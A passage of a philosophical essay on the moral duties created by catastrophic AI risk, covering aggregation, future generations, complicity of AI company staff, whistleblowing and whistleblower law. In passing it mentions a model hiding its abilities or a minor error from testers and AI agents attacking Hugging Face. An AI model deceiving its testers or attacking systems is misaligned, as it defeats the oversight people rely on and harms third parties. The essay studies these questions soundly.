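Curran argues that the strength of a complaint depends on how much an action changes the risk, however high the risk was to begin with. AI risk could be 10 percent, far more than one in a million, but on her view that alone wouldn't strengthen anyone's complaint. She grants that people whose prospects are very bad might deserve some extra weight. Others propose deciding which complaints are relevant before discounting them. All the deaths in the catastrophe would then count as relevant, which would settle the question in favor of the research. But the same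 rule would make the islander's death outweigh any number of shorter journeys, so airlines could never impose even the smallest risk for convenience.

Linking the risks seems to matter less than this argument requires. Each member of the public has the same chance of dying, and would gain as much from the research, whether the risks are separate or shared. Curran replies that expected numbers matter only as a guide to what will actually happen and to how people can justify their choices. The reply is plausible when the risk is one in two million. But applied to the company, it would mean that a gamble with everyone's life is easier to justify than a product that is sure to kill 800 million people. The company could say that it did not expect anyone to die, but nobody would accept that excuse from a man who pointed a gun with one bullet in its ten chambers at a stranger and pulled the trigger.

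### Volcanoes and safety programmes

Curran sees that her argument may prove too much. In one example, a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing a city of 10 million people. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead cure a patient, Donald. Most people think the government should fund the project. Contractualism seems to favour Donald, since each resident has only a 0.05 percent chance of dying.

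One of Curran's two replies is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A country that protects itself against many floods, earthquakes and eruptions will almost certainly save someone, and can justify the programme to Donald by pointing to the people it saves. But Curran admits that this reply also justifies useless projects if they are grouped with useful ones. It also fails to justify a programme that has only a 70 percent chance of saving anyone, unless contractualists allow some aggregation.

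Her other reply is that the chance of saving anyone is small for different reasons in the two cases. Evacuation plans rarely save lives because eruptions are rare, but the plans work, so over enough time they will save lives. Efforts to shape the distant future are unlikely to help because nobody knows how to make them work, and waiting longer does not improve the odds.

AI safety resembles neither case exactly. The danger may come within a few years, so a successful method could save people now alive. But the risk may be high while the methods remain unproven, which is the reverse of the volcano case. The appeal to programmes does not fully solve the problem either. Even if all safety work combined removed a 10 percent risk, there would be a 90 percent chance that it had saved nobody. But each person would have gained four years of life on average, which is not a trivial claim. Contractualists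 have much better grounds for a large joint effort against AI risk than for one person's part in it.

### People who do not exist yet

Curran's conclusion is even stronger for the far future. She assumes for the sake of argument that people born 10,000 years from now have the same kind of claims as people alive today, which sets aside the non-identity problem. Even so, their claims are weak, because nobody can do much to improve any one person's prospects. Curran makes exceptions for projects that are likely to succeed, such as leaving money in trust. Speeding up scientific progress by five years might also succeed, but it would benefit each later person only slightly.

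Charlotte Unruh reaches a similar conclusion in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2025), which Chappell quotes at length in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. Unruh argues that the duty to help others is limited from the start, rather than a general duty to do the most good that people escape only when the sacrifice is too large. People must help often enough, but they may choose whom to help and how. If giving up one's career for the present generation and giving it up for future ones are both beyond duty, the size of the future makes no clear difference to what anyone owes. On this view, a shareholder who spent $45 million on malaria nets would have done his part, however many future people AI safety research might have helped.

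In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh argues that future people, unlike strangers in a distant galaxy, have a special relationship with us because we bring them into existence. We could compare this to parenthood. A couple may have no duty to have a child, but if they have one, they owe it a great deal. By analogy, people today would have a strong duty not to leave their descendants under an AI-run tyranny, and a much weaker duty, if any, to have descendants at all.

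In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener also argues that we have reason to care less about people in the far future than about our contemporaries, because caring equally would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He adds that we should probably still do much more for future people than we do now.

Floris (2026) defends duties to distant people more directly in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*. He imagines that people today take trivial benefits for themselves instead of preventing severe climate damage 2,000 years from now, and that by luck a later generation repairs the damage. Floris thinks that today's people still wronged the distant ones at the moment they chose. To explain how someone can wrong people who don't exist, he calls them "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He thinks they already have rights,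 much as the dead can have a claim that we respect their wishes.

But Floris argues that expected persons have a lower moral status than living ones. He reasons that we care about expected persons only because they will become actual persons, so actual personhood is the source of their value and must be worth more. On his view, a serious interest of future people can outweigh a trivial interest of ours, but living people come first when the interests are equally serious. If the same money could either prevent the climate damage or feed people who are starving now, Floris would feed the starving. He concludes that improving the far future is a key moral priority, but not the most important one.

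It is doubtful that being a "source of value" implies lower status. Suppose someone buries poison that will injure a child who is certain to be born next year. The injury would be as serious as the same injury to a living child, and it is hard to see why the right against it should be weaker before the child is born. Another difficulty is that if status depends on how likely people are to exist, a company that makes extinction more likely also weakens the rights of the people whose existence it threatens.

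### What is wrong with extinction itself

Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys the whole future. According to City Journal, the philosopher Kieran Setiya finds it natural to think that killing 99 percent would be almost as bad as killing everyone. Contractualism supports this view if only the living have complaints, because moving from the smaller war to the larger one raises each living person's risk of death by just one percentage point.

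In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent future people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or early death to people now alive, and cause them psychological distress. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint and the loss of civilisation does not harm any particular person. By this reasoning, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged if everyone freely decided not to have children. An AI catastrophe would terribly wrong the people it killed or frightened, but no one else.

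Chappell would dispute the point about people who never exist. In *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, he notes that we can avoid creating a miserable child for that child's own sake, even though the child then never exists. He sees no reason in principle why we could not also create happy people for their own sake. But as Mogensen suggested, such reasons might justify creating happy lives without requiring it.

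Frick's essay, *On the survival of humanity*, offers a different reason to prevent extinction. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for its members' happiness. The right response to such value is to preserve it, as people preserve a great work of art, rather than to create as many happy lives as possible. This explains why the death of the last 1 percent of people would be a special loss even if no future person has a claim to be born.

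A contractualist can accept Frick's point, because Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other. Humanity's survival could matter in some other way, as the survival of other species does. That would give the engineer a good reason to move into safety research, but probably not a duty. Few people think anyone must give up a career to save another species or a language, although humanity may be much more valuable than either.

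### The price of refusing to add up

Critics who deny that it is even better to help the far future face a different problem. Wilkinson shows that they must give up principles that are very hard to doubt. One of his arguments works with just a few people:

1. If we help the present, Ann has a very good life, and Ben and Carl, who live later, have okay lives.
2. If we help the future, Ann has an okay life. Dora and Eve live later instead of Ben and Carl, and have very good lives.
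3. Now imagine that Ann and Ben have very good lives and Carl has an okay one. This is better than helping the present, because Ben gains and nobody loses.
4. It is also exactly as good as helping the future, if it doesn't matter which person has which life, since both outcomes contain two very good lives and one okay one.
5. So helping the future is better than helping the present.

One objection to the conclusion is that it matters who has which life. Wilkinson responds by deriving the same result from only the assumption that outcomes with equal numbers of people can be compared. He extends his results to actions that make the future population larger, as preventing extinction would, by also assuming that adding an extremely happy person does not make an outcome worse.

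These arguments concern which outcomes are better, and contractualists can accept them all. Curran sets aside the ranking of outcomes and claims that people may have no duty to bring about the better one, and may even have a duty not to. Wilkinson's results therefore don't refute her, but they make it harder for the nurse to say that the far future doesn't matter at all.

Cases where one person's claim competes with everyone's safety raise a more direct doubt about refusing to add up people's claims. Suppose a company could release a powerful AI system today, with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, or make it safe by waiting a year. One woman is dying of a disease that the system would cure at once if it didn't kill everyone. She has a 90 percent chance of living if the company releases the system today, and will certainly die if it waits. Waiting raises everyone else's chance of survival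 by only 10 percentage points. If we compare claims one at a time, hers is the strongest, so the company should risk 8 billion lives for her sake.

A contractualist could answer that saving her doesn't justify endangering others. But that answer doesn't help if the system will be released automatically and someone must choose between stopping it and treating her, because then nobody imposes the risk. Allowing some aggregation solves the problem. Hardly anyone thinks a person must accept a one-in-ten chance of death to save a stranger, so by Voorhoeve's standard a 10 percent risk is relevant to the woman's death, and the 8 billion claims can be added together. This is the most defensible form of the view, but it still gives the engineer's one-in-a-billion effect no weight against a patient who needs treatment today. It also needs a threshold somewhere between one in ten and one in a billion,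 and nobody has a good account of where that is.

Curran does not claim to have refuted longtermism. She notes that someone could take her argument as a reason to accept aggregation instead. She still thinks that no one should let a man die to keep a train on time, and that a plausible theory should at least permit people to reduce catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no consistent theory can support both judgments.

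### When each duty is too weak

If everyone may refuse to give because each other person's claim on them is weak, a disaster that they could prevent together will happen. Suppose again that 100 million people could each give $6,000 and together lower the risk by one percentage point. The nurse's gift alone would give every other person an eighth of a second of life on average, so nobody could reasonably demand it. The same is true of every other donor's gift. Yet if none of them gives, the expected number of deaths is 80 million higher than if they all do.

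Scanlon's theory offers a partial answer, because it tests general principles rather than single acts. If everyone followed a principle requiring these gifts, each person, donors included, would gain almost five months of life on average, and most donors would lose far less than that. So anyone who can afford $6,000 would find it hard to reject the principle. But she could reasonably reject a principle that requires her to give when almost nobody else does, since her gift would then do almost nothing for anyone.

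The same reasoning applies to careers. If 10,000 people moved into safety research and together cut the risk by ten percentage points, everyone would gain an average of four years of life. An engineer with 40 years left who sacrificed a tenth of his well-being would lose about as much as he gained, so he could hardly object to a principle that required the move. If the group cut the risk by only one point, he would lose four years' worth of well-being so that others could gain five months, and he could refuse. His obligation therefore depends on what the whole group could achieve and on whether the group exists.

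If no group exists, contractualists can agree with Stephanie Collins that people should help create one. Voting for a tax or supporting a safety law takes little effort, and a principle requiring everyone to do this much could protect each person from a serious risk. This gives the nurse a reason to spend an evening on politics even if nobody has a claim to her savings.

By the same reasoning, people who create the danger cannot excuse their work by pointing out how little each of them adds to it. If 5,000 employees contribute equally to a 10 percent risk, one employee's share amounts to an expected loss of about seven hours of life for each person on Earth. Even if that seems small compared with giving up a career, a principle that lets each of them do such work permits the whole risk, which is an expected loss of four years for everyone exposed to it.

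## What people owe because they build, govern or profit from AI

If 5,000 employees of an AI company contribute equally to a 10 percent risk of killing all 8 billion people, each accounts for 160,000 expected deaths. An engineer who works on payment systems could also help to reduce the risk, but only the AI company's employees are adding to it, so the stricter duty not to harm applies to their work.

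The demandingness objection has little force against duties not to harm. Suppose a man's factory leaks poison into a town's water, and he can stop the leak only by closing the factory, which would bankrupt him. Hardly anyone would think it too demanding to require him to close it, although few would expect a stranger to go bankrupt buying filters for the town. The owner had no right to profit from poisoning people, so he can't count the lost profit as a sacrifice. If the researcher's work wrongly endangers people, she can't count giving up her $700,000 a year as a sacrifice either.

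How much a person would have to sacrifice to avoid endangering others still matters when the danger is small. Every driver risks killing a pedestrian, but nobody has to give up driving to eliminate that risk. So the strictness of the researcher's duty depends on whether it is morally permissible for her company to impose the risk at all.

A job can also bring role duties, which people have because of the position they hold. A firefighter on duty must often enter a burning house that a passer-by need not. She took the job knowing the danger, the town pays and trains her to do it, and the neighbours stay outside because they expect her to go in. But she may refuse to enter a collapsing building to save the furniture. Safety staff at an AI company are in a similar position if customers and officials rely on them to test its models. An employee who signs off on a test she never ran betrays the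 people who rely on her, even if running it would have delayed a launch and lost her a promotion.

### When a risk wrongs people it never harms

If only actual harm wrongs people, a company that runs a 10 percent risk of killing everyone has wronged nobody as long as nothing happens. But the same view implies that a drunk driver who gets home safely has wronged nobody on the road, which seems mistaken. And if the company did kill everyone, nobody would be left to complain.

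The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that risk is itself a harm, because people have an interest in good prospects and are worse off when those prospects decline, whatever happens later. Stephen Perry disagrees, and it is hard to say what someone has lost if she never hears of a risk and lives to be ninety. John Oberdiek argues instead that imposing risk is wrong because it reduces people's freedom. Someone who hides a trap on a path takes away a safe route, even if every walker misses the trap. By this standard, an AI company that risks extinction does something unusually serious, because it leaves nobody a safe option.

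The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he thinks exposure is acceptable as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because even people who don't drive use ambulances and eat food delivered by lorry. AI does much worse on this test if a shareholder makes $50 million while a farmer who has never used a chatbot runs the same risk of death. Giving the farmer a share of the profits would make the system fairer, but it would help him only if the gamble were worth taking in the first place.

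These philosophers disagree about why risk matters, which affects how they treat tiny or unnoticed risks. But on all these accounts, except the view that only actual harm counts, people have a complaint against a large, avoidable risk of death even if they survive it.

### Häggström on tolerable risk and consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with 40 years to live would trade almost five months of expected life for those five minutes. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. The model could do far more good than a quick crossing, but eight billion lives were at stake, nobody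 had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman had not asked the people affected whether they accepted it.

The taxi comparison is weakest on AI's benefits. If AI could cure fatal diseases, as Bostrom supposes, some of the passengers will die unless the taxi gets across. They might want the driver to attempt the jump, while the parents of a healthy child would not.

Häggström would ignore a 10⁻³⁰ probability of global catastrophe, because even crossing a street is more likely to set one off. He thinks the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million extinction risk deserve serious weight, though he hesitates to base a prohibition on expected value alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for advanced AI their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström says only that his own is well below the present risk,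 which he puts above 10 percent. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases that each carried a 2 percent risk.

Informed consent, the rule doctors follow, is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk. If everyone had a veto, no large engineering project could go ahead, but Hansson argues that it is wrong to speak of informed consent when individuals cannot opt out. Häggström proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be a great improvement, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the people at risk, and their votes could not count as consent from the rest. Even a worldwide majority might have no right to gamble with the lives of those who voted against it.

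Häggström puts the burden on developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks existing tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation, a clever model may hide its abilities, and testers are exposed to the model before they know it is safe. He recalls that before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, physicists concluded that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere but that more work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead anyway.

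*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) assigns the burden of proof in the same way, but adds that this does not amount to prohibiting the technology. It could become a ban in practice if no test could ever satisfy the critics. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, suggests a more workable standard, with stronger evidence required the worse and less reversible a failure would be. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI has no accident record from which to calculate such a figure, but outsiders can still check a company's work. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none whose central claim had been independently checked. The sample is small, but even someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should want better evidence before putting everyone's life at risk.

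Häggström concludes that the leading companies are acting impermissibly. His conclusion depends on a high estimate of the risk, which Thorstad, for one, would reject. But the duty to produce evidence doesn't depend on a high estimate, because a company that is creating the danger can't reasonably ask everyone else to prove the danger is real.

### Who shares responsibility

Most people at an AI company never decide whether to build a dangerous system, but they may still be complicit if building it is wrong. Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by knowingly contributing to what others do, so they are not complicit if building the system is permissible.

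Kutz's account of joint projects also covers wrongs, so anyone who intentionally takes part in a joint wrong is accountable for it even if they make no difference. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), Kutz applies this to the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. No single airman could have prevented the firestorm, but according to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, each had a lasting moral connection to it that someone at home in Iowa did not. Each owed regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. A person can therefore be complicit even when leaving would change nothing, which is one reason why pointing out that someone else would take their place does not settle the matter.

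Employees often say they only do their own small job. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) discusses two of Kutz's examples. An engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on military-funded research that will probably go into weapons. Kutz holds both of them accountable, because their work makes sense only as part of the larger project. He thinks Miriam could not keep believing her excuse. Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves very successfully, and asks instead whether a person's description of her job is coherent given the organisation's aims. A safety researcher who says she only protects the public would fail this test if her main task were to help a risky model pass its launch review.

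Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, drops the need for intention and blames anyone who knowingly takes part. Lepora (2017) requires more than this, namely a contribution that causes the wrong or might have done so. With Robert Goodin, Lepora also proposed a formula for blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

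Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Contribution depends mainly on how central her part was, how close it came to the wrong and whether anyone could reverse it. Shared purpose is how far she wanted what the wrongdoers wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame, because his responsibility is zero. The formula works better as a checklist than as a sum, because its second part ignores how bad the wrong is, so sharing the purpose of a petty theft would add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a murder.

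None of the people in the table wants a catastrophe. The wrong they might share in is exposing everyone to an unjustified risk.

| Person | Knowledge | Contribution | Centrality | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model trainer | knows the warnings and some test results | makes models more capable | high if few others could do the work | wants more capable models |
| safety researcher | often knows the failures best | makes models safer, but also easier to sell | usually low | wants safe models, but may accept the race |
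| accountant | has read the news | keeps the company running | very low | wants accurate books |
| executive | hears warnings from all sides | decides what to build and release | essential | makes the plan |
| investor | can read the public warnings | supplies money | high for an early backer, negligible for someone with a pension | wants profit |
| paying user | often knows little | pays $240 a year | negligible | wants a useful chatbot |

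The executive is the clearest case of complicity, followed by the trainer. The trainer works voluntarily, since the risk of losing a well-paid job hardly puts her in the teller's position. On Lawson's view, the accountant is slightly complicit if he understands the danger, though his work is only remotely connected to it. But if he finds evidence of a faked test and managers rely on his silence, his part becomes much larger.

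A safety researcher at an AI company might be complicit and still be doing the right thing. Lepora and Goodin were thinking of aid workers who give supplies to a warlord because people will otherwise starve. They think the workers should admit that they are contributing to a wrong and then show that refusing would be worse. For the safety researcher, that means saying what her work does for the company's sales and reputation as well as for safety.

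Investors and users may each contribute only a little to an AI company, which makes it harder to say whether they are responsible for what it does. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, describes a villain who asks hundreds of criminals for small donations to hire an assassin and collects far more than he needs. No single donation makes a difference, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward argues that this is because the donors authorise the villain to act for them. Shareholders with voting rights come closer to authorising a company in this way than customers do, because they help choose the directors who run it on their behalf. The nurse is only buying a product, so her $20 a month does not make her responsible for a reckless training run, though it would be hard to say the same if she paid in order to speed up the race.

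### Refusing, warning and keeping confidences

Employees can avoid some wrongs by refusing a task. If a manager tells a researcher to delete an unfavourable test result or switch off a monitor before a dangerous experiment, she should refuse, even if a colleague will then do it. She can refuse without revealing any secrets or predicting how the company will respond. But she need not refuse every task she thinks unwise, since an organisation could not function if employees refused whenever they disagreed.

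She should also warn people who can fix the problem. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, members should report signs of risks that might cause harm. They may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing, though careless reports can do harm too. American engineers have a similar code, under which they should put public safety first and notify their employer and any other appropriate authority when someone overrules their judgement and endangers life. Unlike doctors, AI researchers need no licence, so they can ignore such codes without losing the right to work. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) calls a Hippocratic oath for mathematicians necessary but not sufficient.

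Employees also promise to keep secrets, and at an AI company some of those secrets protect the public. A stolen model or a leaked recipe for a pathogen could cause the disaster that a whistleblower fears. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, meant to reconcile openness with the need to protect dangerous information and commercial secrets. An outside checker could then see evidence that the company keeps from the public. A promise of confidentiality is a good reason to tell only the smallest audience that can act, but it can't oblige anyone to hide a serious danger from everybody.

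A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a warning from a leak. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes (Koch and colleagues, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*,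 2026).

Koch and colleagues, who support whistleblowers, side with the researchers. The public evidence doesn't settle what happened, but if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished him for doing what it employed him to do. An outside investigation is much less useful when staff are afraid to speak to the investigators.

### Telling the public

The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known conditions for whistleblowing. He thought employees are permitted to go public if:

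1. the company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public;
2. they have reported the problem to their superior;
3. they have then tried every internal channel, up to the board.

They are obliged to do so if, in addition:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. they have good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

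Under De George's conditions, the researcher must speak if she has copies of a faked safety test, the board has ignored her and a regulator could stop the launch. If she has only her own estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, she meets the fourth condition less easily, because informed people disagree. De George would then let her speak but not require it. His third condition also poorly fits a danger that might arrive within weeks, because the launch could happen before she has tried every channel.

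Michael Davis objected that De George treats the whistleblower as a rescuer. Whistleblowers often suffer badly and rarely prevent the harm, so few would ever have a duty to speak under De George's conditions. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, testified about the decision after the shuttle had exploded, when he could no longer save the crew. Davis argues that the duty comes from complicity. People must reveal what they know if they justifiably believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak. This explains why a model trainer might have to speak even if she expects to fail, but it explains less well why the accountant should reveal the faked test, since his work had almost nothing to do with it. He has a rescuer's duty, for which De George's conditions are the better guide.

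Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola think both approaches treat whistleblowing too much as a lone act of conscience. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019), they treat it as part of what members of an organisation owe one another, because each must be able to account for how they use the powers of their position. Reporting an abuse is then an ordinary part of the job, and the organisation has a duty to provide safe ways to do it. This account fits government offices best, since officials hold their powers on the public's behalf, while a company can follow all its own rules and still endanger outsiders.

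The warnings from Anthropic in September 2026 were unusual because they contained opinions and no secret documents. Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that neither company was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs and publicly confirmed much of this. As Nolan reports, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic had no alignment plan and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

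They told voters and legislators what people inside the company think, which outsiders could not have done. But being honest about a danger doesn't end a person's part in it. Neither man can plead ignorance after saying this in public, and each needs a good reason to continue his work. Whether safety research is such a reason is part of the question of whether to stay.

### What the law protects

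In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter demanding a "right to warn", according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

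California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, goes further. But Sayidali and colleagues say that it protects a safety disclosure only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An early sign of trouble, such as a model hiding a minor error from its testers, may not meet that threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection.

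A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 two of them proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August 2026 Congress had still passed neither. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, set out what the bill would and would not do:

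| Act | Protection under the bill |
|---|---|
| telling a manager with authority to act | yes |
| telling a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress | yes |
| reporting a breach of state AI law | no, unless it also involves a breach of federal law or a covered danger |
| refusing an order the employee believes is illegal | none stated |
| telling the public | none stated |
| reporting as an employee of an outside testing group | probably none |

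Employees who won a case could get their jobs back and receive twice the pay they lost. But a company might argue in its defense that it responded appropriately to the danger, which is often the point in dispute. Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees' unvested shares and immigration status, since an employee on a work visa may have to leave the country if she loses her job.

Weak legal protection makes speaking out riskier, and that risk can excuse someone from speaking out when their duty to do so is a duty to rescue others. It is a much weaker excuse for faking a test or carrying out a dangerous order. Legislators could reduce the risk, so they have a correspondingly strong reason to do so.

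### Executives, investors and officials

An executive can delay a launch, pay for outside tests or tell the government about an accident, which no employee can do. Häggström lists four reasons why company leaders might continue despite knowing the danger: someone else will build the technology anyway, their own company should get there first, they trust themselves to manage it, and the market rewards speed. He adds that explaining their behavior doesn't necessarily excuse it. An executive who really fears careless rivals should support rules that bind everyone, including himself, even when they would hurt his company. His duty to shareholders doesn't permit him to risk the lives of people who never invested in it.

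Executives also owe the public prompt reports of accidents. Koch and colleagues say OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. When a company reports an accident late, other companies lose the chance to protect themselves, and voters have to judge the risk without the evidence they most need.

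Investors can vote for directors who take safety seriously, ask how the company tests its models and refuse to put new money into a reckless project. An early backer or a large fund has a real chance of being heard. For a nurse whose pension fund owns a few shares, these duties require little more than writing to the fund. An investor who sells shares to someone else stops profiting from the company, but the company has as much money as before, and the vote passes to a buyer who may care less about safety.

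Officials and legislators hold their power in order to act for others. The demandingness objection hardly applies to their official decisions, since a legislator who votes for a safety law does not pay for it out of her own savings. She may lose donors or an election, but these are normal risks of a position she sought. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause a catastrophe, and that existing rules deal piecemeal with smaller dangers such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

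Lawmakers may sincerely not know which law to pass. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) warns that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave society unprotected. SB 53 is an attempt to avoid both problems. Under it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the state gains powers to check what they say. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, the White House instead obtained an agreement, which President Trump called "morally binding", that companies would, among other things, work with outside evaluators. Two days later, according to Koch and colleagues, OpenAI fired the three researchers.

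An official who is unsure how large the risk is can therefore be justified in choosing a modest law, but her uncertainty doesn't excuse her from obtaining the evidence that the companies hold. If citizens can consent to the risk only through their governments, she can't consent for them without finding out how large it is.

### Whether a job can create or cancel a duty

Resigning ends some of the duties that come with a job, so an employee might argue that those duties can't be strict. A former firefighter, for example, has no special duty to enter burning houses. But a firefighter can't escape that duty by resigning at the door while a family is inside. Other duties survive resignation because they never depended on the job alone. A factory owner is still responsible for a past leak after he sells the factory. Similarly, a researcher who knows that a test was faked still knows it after she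 leaves, and the model she trained is still in use.

Other employees make the opposite claim, that doing their job makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. Arthur Applbaum tests this in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) with Charles-Henri Sanson, who served as executioner of Paris under the king and then under the revolutionaries who killed the king. Practising his profession did not make it right for Sanson to behead innocent people. A surgeon may cut people open and a judge may imprison them, but these permissions come from the patient's consent or a fair legal system, not from the job title alone. If a company has no right to expose everyone to a large risk, it can't give that right to the people it hires.

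Holding employees complicit does not reduce their leaders' responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. An executive who can stop the whole project answers for all 800 million expected deaths, even if 5,000 people helped him. Leaders could still use talk of complicity to shift blame to their staff, for example by dismissing a junior engineer after an accident and keeping the strategy that caused it. The engineer may also have had less choice than the executive, especially if she needed her job to stay in the country.

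## Joining, staying at or leaving an AI company, and changing career

People who worry about AI and still take jobs at AI companies often say that someone less careful would otherwise have the job. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this reasoning in 1973 through the case of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor. His wife has to work, and the strain of this is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

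Utilitarians tell George to take the chemical weapons job, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly than under his rival. Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, objects that they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. They instead accept negative responsibility, which Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) describes as holding people responsible even for things that others do. Williams uses "integrity" to mean a unity between a person's deepest commitments and his actions. If George takes the job, developing chemical weapons becomes his own project instead of his rival's.

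Williams considers two ways in which a utilitarian might still let George refuse. First, George might feel so guilty in the job that the harm outweighs the good. But if taking the job is right, the guilt is irrational, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little weight. Second, George's example might encourage others to do worse things, but Williams thinks his decision is not public enough to influence anyone. An AI researcher's decision can be very public, so her example may matter a great deal.

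### What the next candidate would do

The older chemist was relying on replaceability, the fact that if one person declines a job, someone else will usually take it. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) concludes that a person's impact is the difference between what she would do in a post and what the next candidate would do. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her impact is one life a week.

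The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose the researcher is one of the 5,000 employees who each account for 160,000 expected deaths, and her project will last two years. Let *d* be the deaths she would add by staying, *r* the deaths a replacement would add over the same two years, and *q* the share of that time for which her post would stand empty. By leaving, she saves

*d* − (1 − *q*)*r*

people in expectation. If the company fills the post within a month, *q* is 1/24. A replacement who is 5 percent less productive would add 152,000 deaths over the full period, so leaving saves about 14,300 people. A more reckless replacement might add 170,000, and then leaving costs about 2,900 lives. The answer depends on a comparison with someone she has probably never met.

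In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) points out that a replacement would otherwise be doing other work. Suppose there are two safety posts. Without the engineer, Ana would fill the better one and produce 9 units of useful research, while Ben would fill the other and produce 6. If the engineer takes Ana's post and produces 10, Ana takes Ben's post and produces 8, and Ben goes back to ordinary software. The total rises from 15 to 18, so the engineer adds 3 units, rather than just the 1 by which he outperforms Ana. Similarly, if the researcher leaves and her company replaces her with someone from a public safety institute, the institute loses a member of staff.

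### Where this reasoning fails

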